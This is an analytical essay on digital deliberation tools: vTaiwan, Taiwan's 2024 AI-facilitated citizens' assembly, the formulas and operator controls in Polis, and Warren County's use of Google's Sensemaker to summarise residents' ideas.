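The figure of 200,000 participants appears in many descriptions of vTaiwan, but it is less reliable than it looks. MIT Technology Review wrote in 2018 that 200,000 people had taken part in vTaiwan's discussions. New_ Public's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy* refers to about 200,000 users. *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, on the Taiwanese government's PDIS blog, says hundreds of thousands of people debated issues there. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, a 2025 case study based on the volunteers' own account, gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020.

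The mailing list is a much more likely explanation. Even if each of 26 consultations had drawn as many people as the Uber one, and people were counted again each time they returned, the total would be about 45,000. Barry put the average in 2016 at roughly 1,000 people per issue. Broadcasts drew around 20,000 viewers, but watching a meeting is different from taking part in it.

The other claim, that the government implemented 80% of 26 issues, comes from vTaiwan's own website. In August 2018 the site counted 26 cases and said that 80% had led to "decisive government action", an undefined term that could mean a new law or much less. In Noveck's version, 200,000 people had helped to write 26 pieces of national legislation, which turns every case into a law. vTaiwan's December 2023 update, *Where do we go as a society?*, still gives 80% but counts "more than 28" cases. On those figures, vTaiwan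 added only a few cases in over five years, which fits Hsu's account of its decline.

Some pages also still describe an arrangement that has ended. *vTaiwan*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, lists the process as ongoing, run by a government unit, and with compulsory participation by the relevant officials. Anyone who copied the design from that page would wrongly think that officials still had to take part.

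### The 2024 assembly and its automated facilitator

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs opened in 2022. In March 2024 it held an online assembly that Tang has since presented as a response to fraudulent advertisements, many of which used deepfakes, or AI-generated likenesses of real people. The ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* records that participants discussed the broader question of how large online platforms should use AI to deal with false or misleading information.

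Tang has given two accounts of the question in the text-message invitation. In one, it was about a new challenge to "information integrity", and in the other, it was what to do about "deepfake fraud". The difference is small, but the second wording makes the assembly sound closer to the anti-fraud law that Taiwan passed four months later.

The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to organise the event with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid responses, a response rate of less than 1%. They then picked participants to match the population by sex, age and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately. On 23 March, 447 people took part in 44 groups.

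Tang calls the participants statistically representative, which is true only of some traits. About 88% had at least a college degree. The organisers wanted roughly half to need a computer or the internet for their work, in line with the national workforce, but nearly 93% did. This was a serious gap in a discussion of how to protect the public from online deception, because people with less digital experience may well have wanted different protections.

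The groups used Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, which Tang has compared to a "robo-facilitator". It managed the speaking turns, but the organisers set the agenda. They chose four topics, designed several policy options for each and prepared a briefing with advice from seven academics and other experts. Participants watched two short videos, discussed the options and chose questions for a panel of experts. As in other Deliberative Polls, they answered a questionnaire before and after.

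Tang has said that AI "only facilitates" in such an assembly, and that people had to convince the other nine at their table before an idea could go any further. The first claim is broadly accurate, but the second doesn't match the ministry's report. The published percentages came from individual questionnaires about options the organisers had written, and no table had to approve anything. Three of the four topics also opened with a question about how platforms should use AI, which left participants less room to discuss whether platforms should use it at all.

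The commissioners had an interest in how people answered one of the poll's questions. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) lists the Industrial Technology Research Institute as one of the commissioners. The institute and the ministry had set up a centre for evaluating AI products three months earlier. The questionnaire asked whether that centre should test AI systems for information integrity, and 87.9% agreed. People might well have supported the idea anyway, but the organisers were asking them about a new role for the commissioners' own project.

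After the event, 85.3% of participants agreed that large platforms should take primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms dropped by 27.5 percentage points to 55.6%, the largest reported fall. The ministry does not explain the drop. The expert session, the briefing or the discussion could each have contributed, and the event had no comparison group. The automated facilitator seems a less likely cause, because the Finnish trial found similar shifts of opinion with human moderators.

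The ministry's summary of the survey includes the 85% support for platforms' responsibility but omits the matching figure for government and the fall in support for disclosure. Both are in the detailed results further down, so the ministry did not hide them, but anyone who read only the summary would get a more favourable picture of self-regulation than the data support.

The link to the fraud law is weaker than Tang's later accounts suggest. In its report, the ministry claims only that the event "will also correspond to" a draft the cabinet had by then proposed. The draft made platforms responsible for keeping fraudulent advertisements off their services, required them to label deepfakes of people in advertisements, and included fines of up to NT$25 million, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported that May. Assembly members had supported labels for AI-generated content and heavy fines, so the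 draft does overlap with their views. But none of the survey results the ministry published was about advertising, and neither the ministry nor Liu identifies a provision that changed because of the assembly.

### How vTaiwan's volunteers use AI

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act became law in July 2024. By then vTaiwan had no direct government support. Five to seven active volunteers ran it, and a typical event had about 50 participants. The volunteers thought legislators had paid too little attention to how the act's new powers might affect people's rights. In December they held a discussion of the conflict between rights and crime prevention. They could choose the subject without government approval, but the government had no obligation to respond.

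The volunteers still begin with Polis and enter their own seed statement. They then use ChatGPT and Claude to summarise what each opinion group believes and to find the most divisive statements, which the groups discuss in a second, live round. They have also used language models to follow face-to-face discussions and identify points where a new consensus might be forming. A volunteer who writes the prompt can therefore influence both what the groups seem to believe and which disagreements they discuss.

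The main check is that participants vote on whether the summaries are accurate. Few AI consultation tools do this, and it is a good safeguard because people know what they meant. But People Powered does not report how often participants have rejected a summary or what happens when they do. A majority vote could also approve a summary that misrepresents a few people, unless the volunteers count each group's votes separately. Participants at vTaiwan's events are mostly between 20 and 40 and highly educated, so they may not notice when a summary leaves out a concern that is more common among other people.

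One failure happened before there was any summary to vote on. The volunteers had asked an AI to polish participants' comments and remove offensive or emotional language. One comment contained the word 車手, which can mean a driver or someone who withdraws or moves money for a fraud ring, sometimes as a victim of the scheme. The AI replaced it with a phrase that the volunteers translate as "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused other participants.

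The rewording mattered in a discussion of fraud and rights because participants might want to argue about whether such a person is a criminal or another victim. The AI had settled that question for them when it was supposed to improve only the tone. The volunteers blame part of the problem on the models' weaker command of Traditional Chinese and now insist on human review. A simpler remedy would be to show each contributor the new version before anyone else sees it.

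The volunteers' proposal on the fraud law later passed the threshold on Join, and a follow-up meeting was due in October 2025. The volunteers had chosen the subject and run the discussion without the government, but they had to use its platform, Join, to get an official answer.

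## Polis: what the operator of an open-source system can decide

vTaiwan's volunteers could carry on without government support partly because Polis, the software they use, is free and open source, so anyone can read, copy and run its code. Development began in 2012, and an American non-profit, the Computational Democracy Project, now maintains it. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected data from 271 Polis conversations, as the developers call them, and studied 119 of them closely. The sample isn't random, because it contains only conversations whose data was available online, but Gelauff knew of no earlier study of Polis data on this scale.

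### From votes to opinion groups

The operator writes a question and enters some seed statements. Participants then see one statement at a time, each up to 140 characters long, and can agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements.

The software stores votes in a table called the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, and in large conversations more than 90% of the cells can be empty, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023). *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' main account of the method, explains that the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, so most of the numbers behind a large opinion map are averages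 rather than actual votes.

The software then reduces the matrix to two dimensions using principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. It keeps the top two directions and plots each person as a point on a flat map, so that people who voted alike are usually close together. Someone who has voted only a few times would end up near the centre, because most of their row consists of averages, so the software moves such people outwards to compensate. The map loses detail; in the Uber consultation, it captured about 28% of the variation in the votes.

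The software then groups the points with k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving. It tries between two and five groups and picks the number that gives the most clearly separated groups. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, unless they voted on everything available. This could exclude many people, since a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six votes or fewer in their first session.

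The resulting report shows the groups, the statements that best distinguish each one and the statements with broad support. Among the conversations for which Gelauff had a reported number of groups, about 75% had exactly two. But the software cannot report a single group, so it will divide people even when they mostly agree. An official who reads that the public has split into two camps should look at how far apart the camps are.

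### Which statement counts as the consensus

To find common ground, Polis uses a measure called group-informed consensus. For each group, the software adds one to the number of agreements and divides by the number of votes plus two. It then multiplies the results across all the groups:

consensus score = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2) × …

A is the number of people in a group who agreed with the statement, and N is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. Adding one to A and two to N gives a statement with no votes a neutral value of one half in each group and keeps a few early votes from producing an extreme score.

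Suppose group A has 200 people and group B has 100, and everyone votes on two statements. Statement 1 gets 190 agree votes from group A and 50 from group B. Statement 2 gets 144 from group A and 72 from group B.

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among all 300 people | 80% | 72% |
| Consensus score with two groups | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Consensus score if group A splits into two equal halves | 0.44 | 0.37 |
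| Lowest agreement in any group | 50% | 72% |

Statement 1 wins if the operator counts total supporters, but statement 2 wins under the Polis formula because half of group B did not support statement 1. A council might prefer the total if it wants to know what most residents would accept, or the Polis formula if it is worried about imposing a decision on group B. The choice of measure determines which statement is reported to the council as the consensus.

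The number of groups also affects the ranking. If the software splits group A into two groups of 100 with identical opinions, statement 1 scores higher again, although nobody has changed a vote, because the extra group multiplies its score by another 0.94 and statement 2's by another 0.72. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) measures consensus by the lowest approval in any group, which would favour statement 2 in both cases.

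This matters because the groups are not stable. Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes and moderation decisions arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone and got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations, usually a higher one. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are better, but an operator who presents "the three opinion groups" as a fact about the public overstates what the software has found.

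Other researchers question the method itself. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) doubts that standard clustering is a sound choice for deliberation and points to "fair clustering" methods, which aim to represent participants' attitudes fairly. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Naveen Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory (the mathematical study of collective decisions) than by Polis's summary.

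A more basic objection is that agreement on separate statements isn't consensus. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis after one experiment because it saw "no substantive connections" between the statements that had supposedly produced a consensus. Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, calls such results "illusions of consensus" because people vote on isolated sentences and never have to work out a position together. Connor describes the consensus statements as the ones with the most agreement within each group, which is not how the formula works, but the objection doesn't depend on that. It is strongest when Polis is the whole process, but vTaiwan followed the voting with meetings, where people could at least argue about what the statements meant.

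### What the operator decides

The operator first writes the topic text. The Computational Democracy Project's *Prompt*, a guide for operators, explains that this text sets the "frame, scope, and tone" of what people submit and can state what is off topic. The developers recommend open questions and advise against leading ones, such as whether to ban all guns, but the software accepts both.

The operator also chooses the seed statements. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, an experienced facilitator's notes, compares them to chalk lines on a playing field, because they show people what they are allowed to say. If every seed is written like a policy document, people may not submit a complaint or a joke. *Seed Comments*, an older page of Polis' official documentation, recommends covering both sides of the issue.

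In Gelauff's data, the median operator entered 23 seeds before voting began. Seeds made up about 18% of the final statements in the median conversation, and 77% in one conversation. A majority agreed with 70% of the seeds, compared with 84% of the statements that participants wrote. Operators therefore don't seem to have used seeds mainly to add statements that were easy to agree with, though we can't tell from these figures which opinions operators left out.

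The operator can also approve or reject each statement participants submit. Under strict moderation, participants see a statement only after the operator approves it. Under permissive moderation, statements appear at once and the operator can remove them later. About half of the conversations Gelauff studied used strict moderation. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* notes that participants get no feedback on whether the operator accepted their statement.

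Operators rejected about 45% of some 37,000 statements that participants submitted, although a few large conversations account for much of that total. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations where participants had few statements to vote on and 30% in those where they had many.

Many rejections are uncontroversial, such as random typing or a remark about being on the bus. Duplicates require more judgement. The developers' guide advises operators who have accepted "We need better traffic management" to reject "Traffic management has been really bad". The two are similar, but the first is a proposal and the second criticises whoever has been managing the traffic. An operator who always keeps the proposal will produce a record that is more polite than what the public submitted. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* warns participants that moderators will reject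 factual claims they can't easily verify. This keeps out false rumours but could also keep out a true accusation against the operator, though the university does at least publish its rules.

To look for signs of bias, Gelauff compared rejected statements with others in the same conversation that had received as many votes. The rejected ones drew 9 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people had passed on them. This is consistent with operators removing confusing or irrelevant statements rather than merely unpopular ones. But the comparison covers only statements that at least ten other people voted on before the operator rejected them. Under strict moderation, rejected statements normally get no votes from other people, so the test can't detect an operator who removes awkward opinions before anyone sees them.

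Operators cannot edit a statement. To change its wording, they have to reject the original and enter a new version as a seed. The developers recommend doing this when a statement contains two ideas. Gelauff found that about 10% of seeds added during a conversation closely matched something a participant had already written. Only 0.2% matched something a participant wrote afterwards, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. The published data does not link an original to its replacement, so outsiders have to guess whether the operator corrected a typo or softened a criticism.

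Operators can stop accepting new statements while voting continues. The developers suggest doing this when a long conversation fills up with duplicates, and telling participants in advance. If an operator closes submissions before a group arrives, its members can only vote on other people's statements.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Conversation Configuration* lists further settings, including whether participants can see the opinion map and whether they have to log in. Showing the map may have hardened the division over Uber, but in 2021 the developers knew of no study that had measured how the map affects people's behavior.

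### How the software chooses what each person sees

Participants can't choose which statement comes next. The software draws one at random, but gives some statements a much higher chance than others, a process the developers call comment routing. The weight of each statement is:

weight = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here, a is the share of people who agreed and p is the share who passed, both adjusted in the same way as the consensus score. E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map, and S is the number of votes it has received. The last term favours new statements because it starts at 9, drops to 5 after five votes and approaches 1 as votes accumulate.

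The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* says that the software gives priority to divisive statements, but the formula also strongly favours agreement. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone supports has 121 times the weight of one everyone opposes, if the two statements separate people equally. After 30 votes, the ratio is 961. People will therefore tend to see statements that others already like, which may make a conversation look more harmonious than it is.

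Passes are just as damaging. If the first five people to see a statement all pass, its weight is about 1/1,300 of what it would be if all five had agreed, other things being equal. This helps filter out nonsense, but it could also bury a good point that is hard to follow. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions a debate among its users and developers over whether technical language leads people to pass when they see expert opinions.

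A statement submitted in the final days gets the bonus for being new, but it can collect votes only from people who visit after that. Most earlier participants have left by then, since only about 8.5% of participants returned for a second session.

A late statement's lack of votes lowers its consensus score. If five people in each of two groups see it and all agree, it scores 0.73. An earlier statement that wins 90 out of 100 votes in each group scores 0.80 and ranks higher despite some opposition. It makes sense to be cautious about ten votes, but the late statement may have had no chance to collect more. Rarely seen statements also have little effect on the map, because the software fills their columns mostly with averages.

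An operator can get a more complete set of votes by admitting fewer statements. When participants had a manageable number to vote on, the median person voted on 93% of them, compared with 15% in more open conversations. They also cast slightly more votes, 33 compared with 27, in about the same time. But admitting fewer statements gives the operator more control over the agenda, because the operator decides which ones are worth other people's attention.

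### What outsiders can check

Polis offers outsiders two important checks, the first of which is that its code is public. According to Participedia's *Polis* (2023), the developers made it open source in 2016 after requests from the Taiwanese government, so the public could not inspect the software used in the Uber consultation a year earlier. Anyone can now read the formulas and look for errors.

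The 2021 paper disclosed a bug that treated rejected statements as if people had voted on them, which distorted the map in heavily moderated conversations. Gelauff reports that another bug switched off the routing formula from March 2025 to July 2026, so every statement had the same chance of appearing. Some operators may have preferred that, but none had chosen it. Open code allowed an outsider to work out what had happened, but it did not prevent conversations from running under the wrong rule for 16 months.

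Open code does not prove that a particular operator used the published version. Many organisations run modified copies on their own servers. The licence requires anyone who offers a modified version to the public over a network to share the code changes, but not the votes.

The second check is the data. An operator can export every statement, including the rejected ones, and every vote with its time. The Computational Democracy Project's *Export* explains that a code beside each statement shows whether the operator allowed it, rejected it or left it undecided. The French government published no such codes for the answers to the Grand Débat. With a Polis export, a journalist can read all the rejected statements in an afternoon and see whether they have something in common.

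But the export leaves out when the operator accepted or rejected a statement, how the settings changed and what the software showed each person. Gelauff also could not reproduce the reported groups from the export. Outsiders can analyze the votes themselves, but they can't confirm that the software correctly produced the groups in the official report.

Some decisions leave no trace in the data, such as not inviting certain people or not asking a certain question. In the bus depot example, an export would show the 60 rejected comments about the parking app. If the operator had said in the topic text that parking was off topic, few residents would have written those comments, and the export would show few rejections.

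All of this assumes that the operator publishes the data. The developers call publication a "preferred practice", and the report stays at a private link until the owner decides to share it. Gelauff obtained usable data for 271 conversations, while the developers wrote in 2023 that thousands had taken place. If an operator publishes nothing, participants cannot tell whether a missing statement was rejected or just rarely shown. If the operator also runs its own server, the developers can't see the data either.

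### Manipulation by participants

Participants can also try to manipulate the result. Polis normally recognises people by a cookie, a small file in their web browser, so someone who clears it or switches to another device counts as a new person. Recognising people this way makes it easy to take part, but also easy to vote repeatedly.

Because the consensus formula protects minorities, it may also protect fake ones. Suppose someone adds 30 accounts to the earlier example that all support statement 1 and oppose statement 2. Overall agreement with statement 2 drops only from 72% to 65%. But if the accounts vote alike on enough other statements, the software puts them in their own group. Statement 2's consensus score then falls from 0.51 to 0.02, and statement 1 becomes the clear winner. The formula is meant to give a real minority of 30 people the same veto. The fake accounts would do much less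 damage if the software put them into one of the existing groups.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* says that there are several ways to cheat and that many would be trivial to detect in the data, but leaves out details that could help attackers. It does not count a large turnout from one camp as cheating, because the others learn what that camp thinks. That is reasonable if Polis is used to map opinions, but less so if a council intends to act on the size of the groups. An organised campaign can also be hard to distinguish from one person using many browsers, because its members may vote almost identically too.

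Gelauff excluded two conversations because of concerns about vote integrity. This suggests that obvious cheating is uncommon, though careful cheating would be harder to spot. Most of these conversations also had low stakes, and more people might try to cheat if governments promised to follow the results.

An operator can require people to log in with a Facebook or Twitter account. This excludes people who don't have one or don't want to link it to their political opinions, and people can still create fake accounts on those sites. The team behind Agora, a related platform, concluded in *What we think about Polis* that it would have to add its own protection against duplicate accounts and a more transparent moderation system.

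### Language models in Polis

The original Polis software analyses votes, not the text of statements, so it works equally well in any language and can't misinterpret them. The developers began to consider changing this in 2023, when Small, Vendrov and colleagues, some of them from the AI company Anthropic, tested the company's model Claude on data from an earlier conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky.

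Claude sorted statements into sensible topics and produced summaries that broadly matched the researchers' own analysis. In one summary, it wrote that a group mostly disagreed with comments about the opioid crisis but did not make clear which side the group was on. A later version of Claude, which could take in all the statements at once, gave clearer results.

The developers warned that a model could invent details or skew a summary through political bias. They proposed showing summaries to participants for correction, as vTaiwan's volunteers now do. They also suggested having a model score how well a summary represents each statement, so that a human editor could look at any that it represents poorly.

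They were more worried about models that write statements for people to vote on. In one test, Claude produced proposed points of consensus such as "we all want a safe, supportive and thriving community". Almost anyone could agree with that, but it gives a council little to act on. The researchers did not test these statements with real participants. They also asked how much machine influence is acceptable in a process meant to reveal human opinions. The Computational Democracy Project's *Introduction* to its methods guide also warns of "the danger of engineering false consensus".

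Small and colleagues gave their strongest warning about predicting votes. A model given someone's earlier votes could estimate quite accurately how likely that person was to agree with another statement, and these estimates could replace the crude averages that now fill the gaps in the matrix. But where 90% of the votes are missing, a completed matrix would contain nine predictions for every real vote, and people with unusual combinations of opinions would be the most likely to be misrepresented. The researchers wrote that it would be "catastrophic" for large-scale deliberation if simulations replaced whole groups of people.

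The new version, Polis 2.0, starts with the less risky uses of language models. Slides by Simon Wright, who works with Polis in New Zealand, describe a trial feature in which a language model writes a report on the conversation as it happens. Planned additions include recommending which statements to reject and helping participants write their own. Operators had said that report writing and moderation were slow and difficult, so there is demand for help with both.

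Each feature would give the model some of the operator's power. A tired operator with 2,000 statements to check may accept most of the recommended rejections. Writing help affects statements before anyone votes on them. The experiment in which Gemma 3 shifted the stance of people's posts while "improving" them is a good reason to test this feature first. Wright also expects fees for the new AI features, so operators who have been able to run Polis without a paid vendor may come to depend on one.

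Outsiders can still inspect part of the new system. *Polis 2.0 Pipeline*, an independent developer's notebook, loads the new statement-mapping code from the public repository and runs it on a published conversation. A report by a commercial language model is harder to check, because outsiders cannot inspect the model and it may give a different answer next time, but they can compare the report with the original statements and votes if the operator has published them.

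## Bowling Green, Kentucky: an AI summary of a county's ideas

Bowling Green is a city of about 76,000 people. In 2018, about 2,000 residents took part in a Polis conversation about local issues, with the local newspaper as media partner, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. Small and colleagues later used the data to test Claude. When the surrounding county, Warren County, returned to Polis in 2025, Sensemaker, a Google tool built on a language model, sorted the residents' ideas and summarized them for the public report.

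### Who started it and who ran it

Doug Gorman became Warren County's judge-executive, the elected head of its government, at the start of 2023. Forecasts showed the county growing from 143,000 people to 233,000 by 2050, and Gorman brought together about 100 local leaders to plan for the growth. StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback* notes that Innovation Engine, a Bowling Green strategy firm, helped with the plan from the beginning.

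Asking the whole county seems to have been Google's idea. Woodruff and Carlson's *How a Kentucky community is using AI* reports that Gorman wanted each of the leaders to consult four or five people they knew. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds technology for social problems, then contacted Gorman about Sensemaker and suggested a much larger consultation. Government Technology's *Bowling Green, Ky., Used AI to Drive Public Engagement* says instead that the local leaders discovered the technology, but doesn't explain how. Either way, this was Jigsaw's first large trial of the tool, so it also needed a county to take part.

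The county commissioned the project, which it called What Could BG Be? Innovation Engine ran the consultation and produced the public report. The Computational Democracy Project supplied Polis, and Polygraph, a data-visualisation studio, turned the results into an interactive website. Jigsaw supplied Sensemaker, researched why residents stayed out of local politics, and later surveyed the participants.

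It is less clear who designed the process. Jigsaw's guide for other communities, *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, credits Innovation Engine with choosing Polis, but elsewhere describes the choice of a deliberation platform, a local organiser and a developer as Jigsaw's own. It also doesn't explain who paid Innovation Engine and Polygraph, which would help to show whom they were working for.

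The organisers asked an open-ended question about what people wanted to see in their community over the next 25 years. Anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could answer. The organisers advertised in nine languages, in places such as international supermarkets, and visited churches, mosques and refugee communities. Tech Brew's *How a small Kentucky city used AI to help chart a course* traces this outreach to Jigsaw's research, which found that people felt they belonged to a church or a sports team more than to the city as a whole.

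Neither the guide nor the public report names the people who moderated the ideas. The Computational Democracy Project leaves moderation to the owner of each Polis conversation, so Innovation Engine probably did it. The report also doesn't give the number of ideas the moderators rejected, but it offers the full data set to the public. If that is a complete Polis export, anyone can look up the rejected ideas.

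### A million votes

Between 14 February and 17 March 2025, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes on 3,940 ideas, according to Polygraph's public report, *We Asked. You answered*. Participants cast an average of 131 votes each, so a typical participant saw only about 3% of the ideas.

The consultation covered the whole county, and its 7,890 participants were about 5.5% of the population if all of them lived there. Many accounts incorrectly describe them as one in ten residents of Bowling Green. The project stored no demographic data, which protected people's privacy but means nobody can check whether the participants resembled the county in age, income or other characteristics.

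Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls the project "the largest town hall in United States history". Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* calls it only one of the largest digital town halls. The project was closer to an open survey, since people on Polis can't reply to one another. Gorman preferred it to a real town hall, where he said 23 people turn up and 20 of them are unhappy.

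The most widely reported result was how much people agreed. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that at least 80% of voters supported 2,370 of the ideas, or 60%. Residents wanted new uses for empty shops and more medical specialists, so they would not have to drive an hour to Nashville to see one. They were divided over legalising marijuana, over private schools and over whether the city should have a branch of Dave & Buster's, an arcade chain for adults.

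Gorman thought anonymity helped, because people could like an idea without knowing that it came from a neighbour whose politics they disliked. That is plausible, but the ideas also didn't state what they would cost. Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* (2025) lists several that nobody opposed, including "Improve and beautify Old Louisville Road", with 58 votes in favour. Few people would vote against that unless they had to choose between it and something else. In the report's AI-written highlights, local taxes appear only in a leftover category, next to international relations.

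Some of these unanimous ideas had only 28 votes, while the average idea had about 260. Even 28 votes to none is decent evidence that most participants would have liked an idea. It is much weaker evidence of what county residents as a whole would have thought, because the participants chose to take part.

### What the county did with the results

Before the consultation, local leaders chose eight themes, including housing, tourism and "storytelling". Sensemaker sorted the residents' ideas into 12 topics, including education, food and agriculture, and the environment. The county still formed its volunteer groups around the original eight themes, with 10 to 12 people in each. These groups would read the results and write recommendations, due in late 2025. Residents could raise any subject, but they could not change how the county had organised the work, so a proposal about schools had to be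 placed under a theme such as talent development.

The county acted faster on some ideas, such as redeveloping the riverfront. More than 80% of voters supported it, and Gorman has said that the county used this result to open talks with the federal government about funding.

By April 2026, the project was feeding the results into the county's comprehensive plan, which guides zoning and public investment and comes up for renewal in 2027. A new analysis combined the votes with the volunteer groups' own draft proposals and emphasized ideas that appeared in both. This is a reasonable way to find ideas that someone is willing to carry out. But it also gave the local leaders a second say, since an idea that thousands of people liked would get less attention if no group had taken it up. Members of several volunteer groups also sat on the committee that reviewed the analysis.

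The same analysis found that residents tended to dislike the idea of branding Bowling Green as an "AI capital". If a technology company had slanted the consultation in its own favour, it would hardly have got this result, or at least would not have reported it.

### How Sensemaker writes a report

According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, the software first uses Gemini, Google's language model, to generate topics, such as transport, and subtopics, such as parking, from the ideas. The operator can also supply the topics. The software then sends the ideas to Gemini in batches, and Gemini assigns each idea to one or more topics.

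Gemini next identifies up to five themes in each subtopic and writes a short description of each theme. At this stage it uses only the text of the ideas, not the votes.

Sensemaker uses the votes to look for common ground. It calculates how many people agreed, disagreed or passed on each idea, then picks out the ideas with the clearest agreement and the clearest division, ignoring any with fewer than 20 votes. Gemini then summarises a sample of the selected ideas and adds citations, so a reader can look up the original wording and the votes behind a sentence in the summary.

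Finally, Gemini condenses the theme descriptions into a summary of each topic, then condenses those summaries into an overview. An idea appears in the overview only if it is kept in every round.

The overview draws on the themes but not on the sections about common ground and disagreement, so the votes have no direct effect on the part most people will read. It lists the five subtopics with the most ideas as the main ones, regardless of how popular those ideas were. If the Bowling Green highlights were produced the same way, a million votes had little or no effect on them.

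The highlights still describe "strong support" for more arts and culture. The votes may well confirm this, and the website lets visitors sort the ideas by agreement. But the Bowling Green Daily News reprinted the highlights as the community's "top priorities", and the number of ideas on a subject cannot show that it is a top priority. Gorman made a similar connection in Google Cloud's account, saying that entertainment venues and activities drew 330 ideas, more than any other subject, and that such data could help to set priorities.

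That first place depended on how Gemini divided the ideas into subtopics. It put all the entertainment venues and activities together but split 574 ideas about transport and infrastructure into six subtopics. Roads and traffic had 209 ideas, public transport 93 and parking 47. Together, these three would have had 349 ideas and taken first place. Gemini also put 21 ideas about homelessness under housing and another 59, on homelessness and social services, under public safety and services, so a reader interested in homelessness would have to look in both places.

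### Where someone could change the report

The operator can add a sentence of context to Gemini's instructions. Jigsaw gives the harmless example of telling Gemini that the ideas come from a conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle. But an operator could write that the county hopes to attract employers, and Gemini might then find more themes about jobs. Readers of the finished report would not see the sentence unless the operator published it.

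The results also vary between runs when nothing has changed. When Jigsaw reran the process, Gemini put ideas into the same topics about 90% of the time. In Bowling Green, the other 10% would be nearly 400 ideas. A 10% change hardly matters for a subtopic with 300 ideas, but it could change the description of one with ten. The toolkit includes a program that repeats the summary many times, which makes replay tests easy. In April 2025, processing about 1,000 statements cost less than a dollar, so a full run on the Bowling Green ideas should have cost less than four dollars.

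Residents could take part in several languages, and software translated their ideas automatically, but Jigsaw had built and tested Sensemaker for English. A badly translated idea could get fewer votes and then be put in the wrong topic, and the person who wrote it might never find out.

The code is open, so outsiders can read the instructions Gemini receives. But they cannot work out Gemini's output from those instructions, whereas they can calculate Polis's results from its formulas.

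Operators can replace Gemini with Claude, Llama or a model on their own computers, and a programmer has to write only two functions to connect a new model. But by default the software runs on Vertex AI, Google's paid cloud service for AI models. A county without programmers will probably keep the default, in which case Google supplies both the tool and the model, and can change or withdraw the model at any time.

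By 2026, Jigsaw had stopped actively maintaining the code and was presenting it as inspiration for other projects. An outside organisation, Cosla, maintains its own version. This is an advantage of open code, since a town that relies on the tool can keep using it after Google stops maintaining it.

The 2026 code also adds ways to influence a report. The operator can list topics or opinions to hide from the published version. The operator may have a good reason, such as removing a category full of jokes. But in the bus depot example, the company could use the same setting to hide every comment about its parking app, and readers would see no gap. The software also scores quotations for qualities such as reasoning and curiosity, and by default shows the highest-scoring ones first. A blunt complaint could end up at the bottom of the page even if many people shared it.

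### Jigsaw's evidence that it worked

Jigsaw reports that 90% of the local leaders it surveyed better understood what the community wanted. The leaders estimated that the AI-generated report had saved them an average of 28 days of work. Google Cloud reports that 83% of surveyed residents expected a better plan as a result. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas* reports that 96% of leaders found it easier to represent their community.

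None of these figures measures whether the report was accurate, because a clear but misleading summary would also leave leaders feeling better informed. Jigsaw conducted the survey itself, its guide doesn't give the number of people who answered, and many of the leaders had presumably helped with the project. The guide lists "feeling heard" among the things the survey measured but gives no result for it.

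The 28 days are an estimate of how long the work would have taken people, since nobody did it by hand. The ideas were short, and at ten seconds each, one person could have read all 3,940 in about 11 hours. Most of the saving must therefore have come from sorting them, making charts and writing the report, which could easily take weeks. With so little to read, it was also quite feasible to check Sensemaker by hand, unlike with the Grand Débat. Two people could have sorted a few hundred ideas independently and compared their results with Gemini's, much as the British government did with Consult.

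Jigsaw's staff checked for hallucinations, meaning statements the model had invented, both themselves and with AI models. They also tested how clearly the topics differed from one another. These checks are useful, but they mostly cover what Gemini included and would not necessarily reveal an idea it had left out.

The public report warns readers to verify its conclusions before using them to make decisions. This is good advice, but it leaves the checking to the officials whose time the tool was supposed to save.

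A vendor that evaluates its own tool can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publish. Jigsaw may have evaluated its tool honestly and still measured what it most wanted to know, which was whether its customers were satisfied. Google Cloud lists Jigsaw's figure of 28 days saved among its "results", Gizmodo reports that AI saved the county that much time, and Apolitical, in a case study written with the help of AI, repeats the number as the project team's estimate. Readers who see the figure from all four organisations could easily think each had confirmed it.

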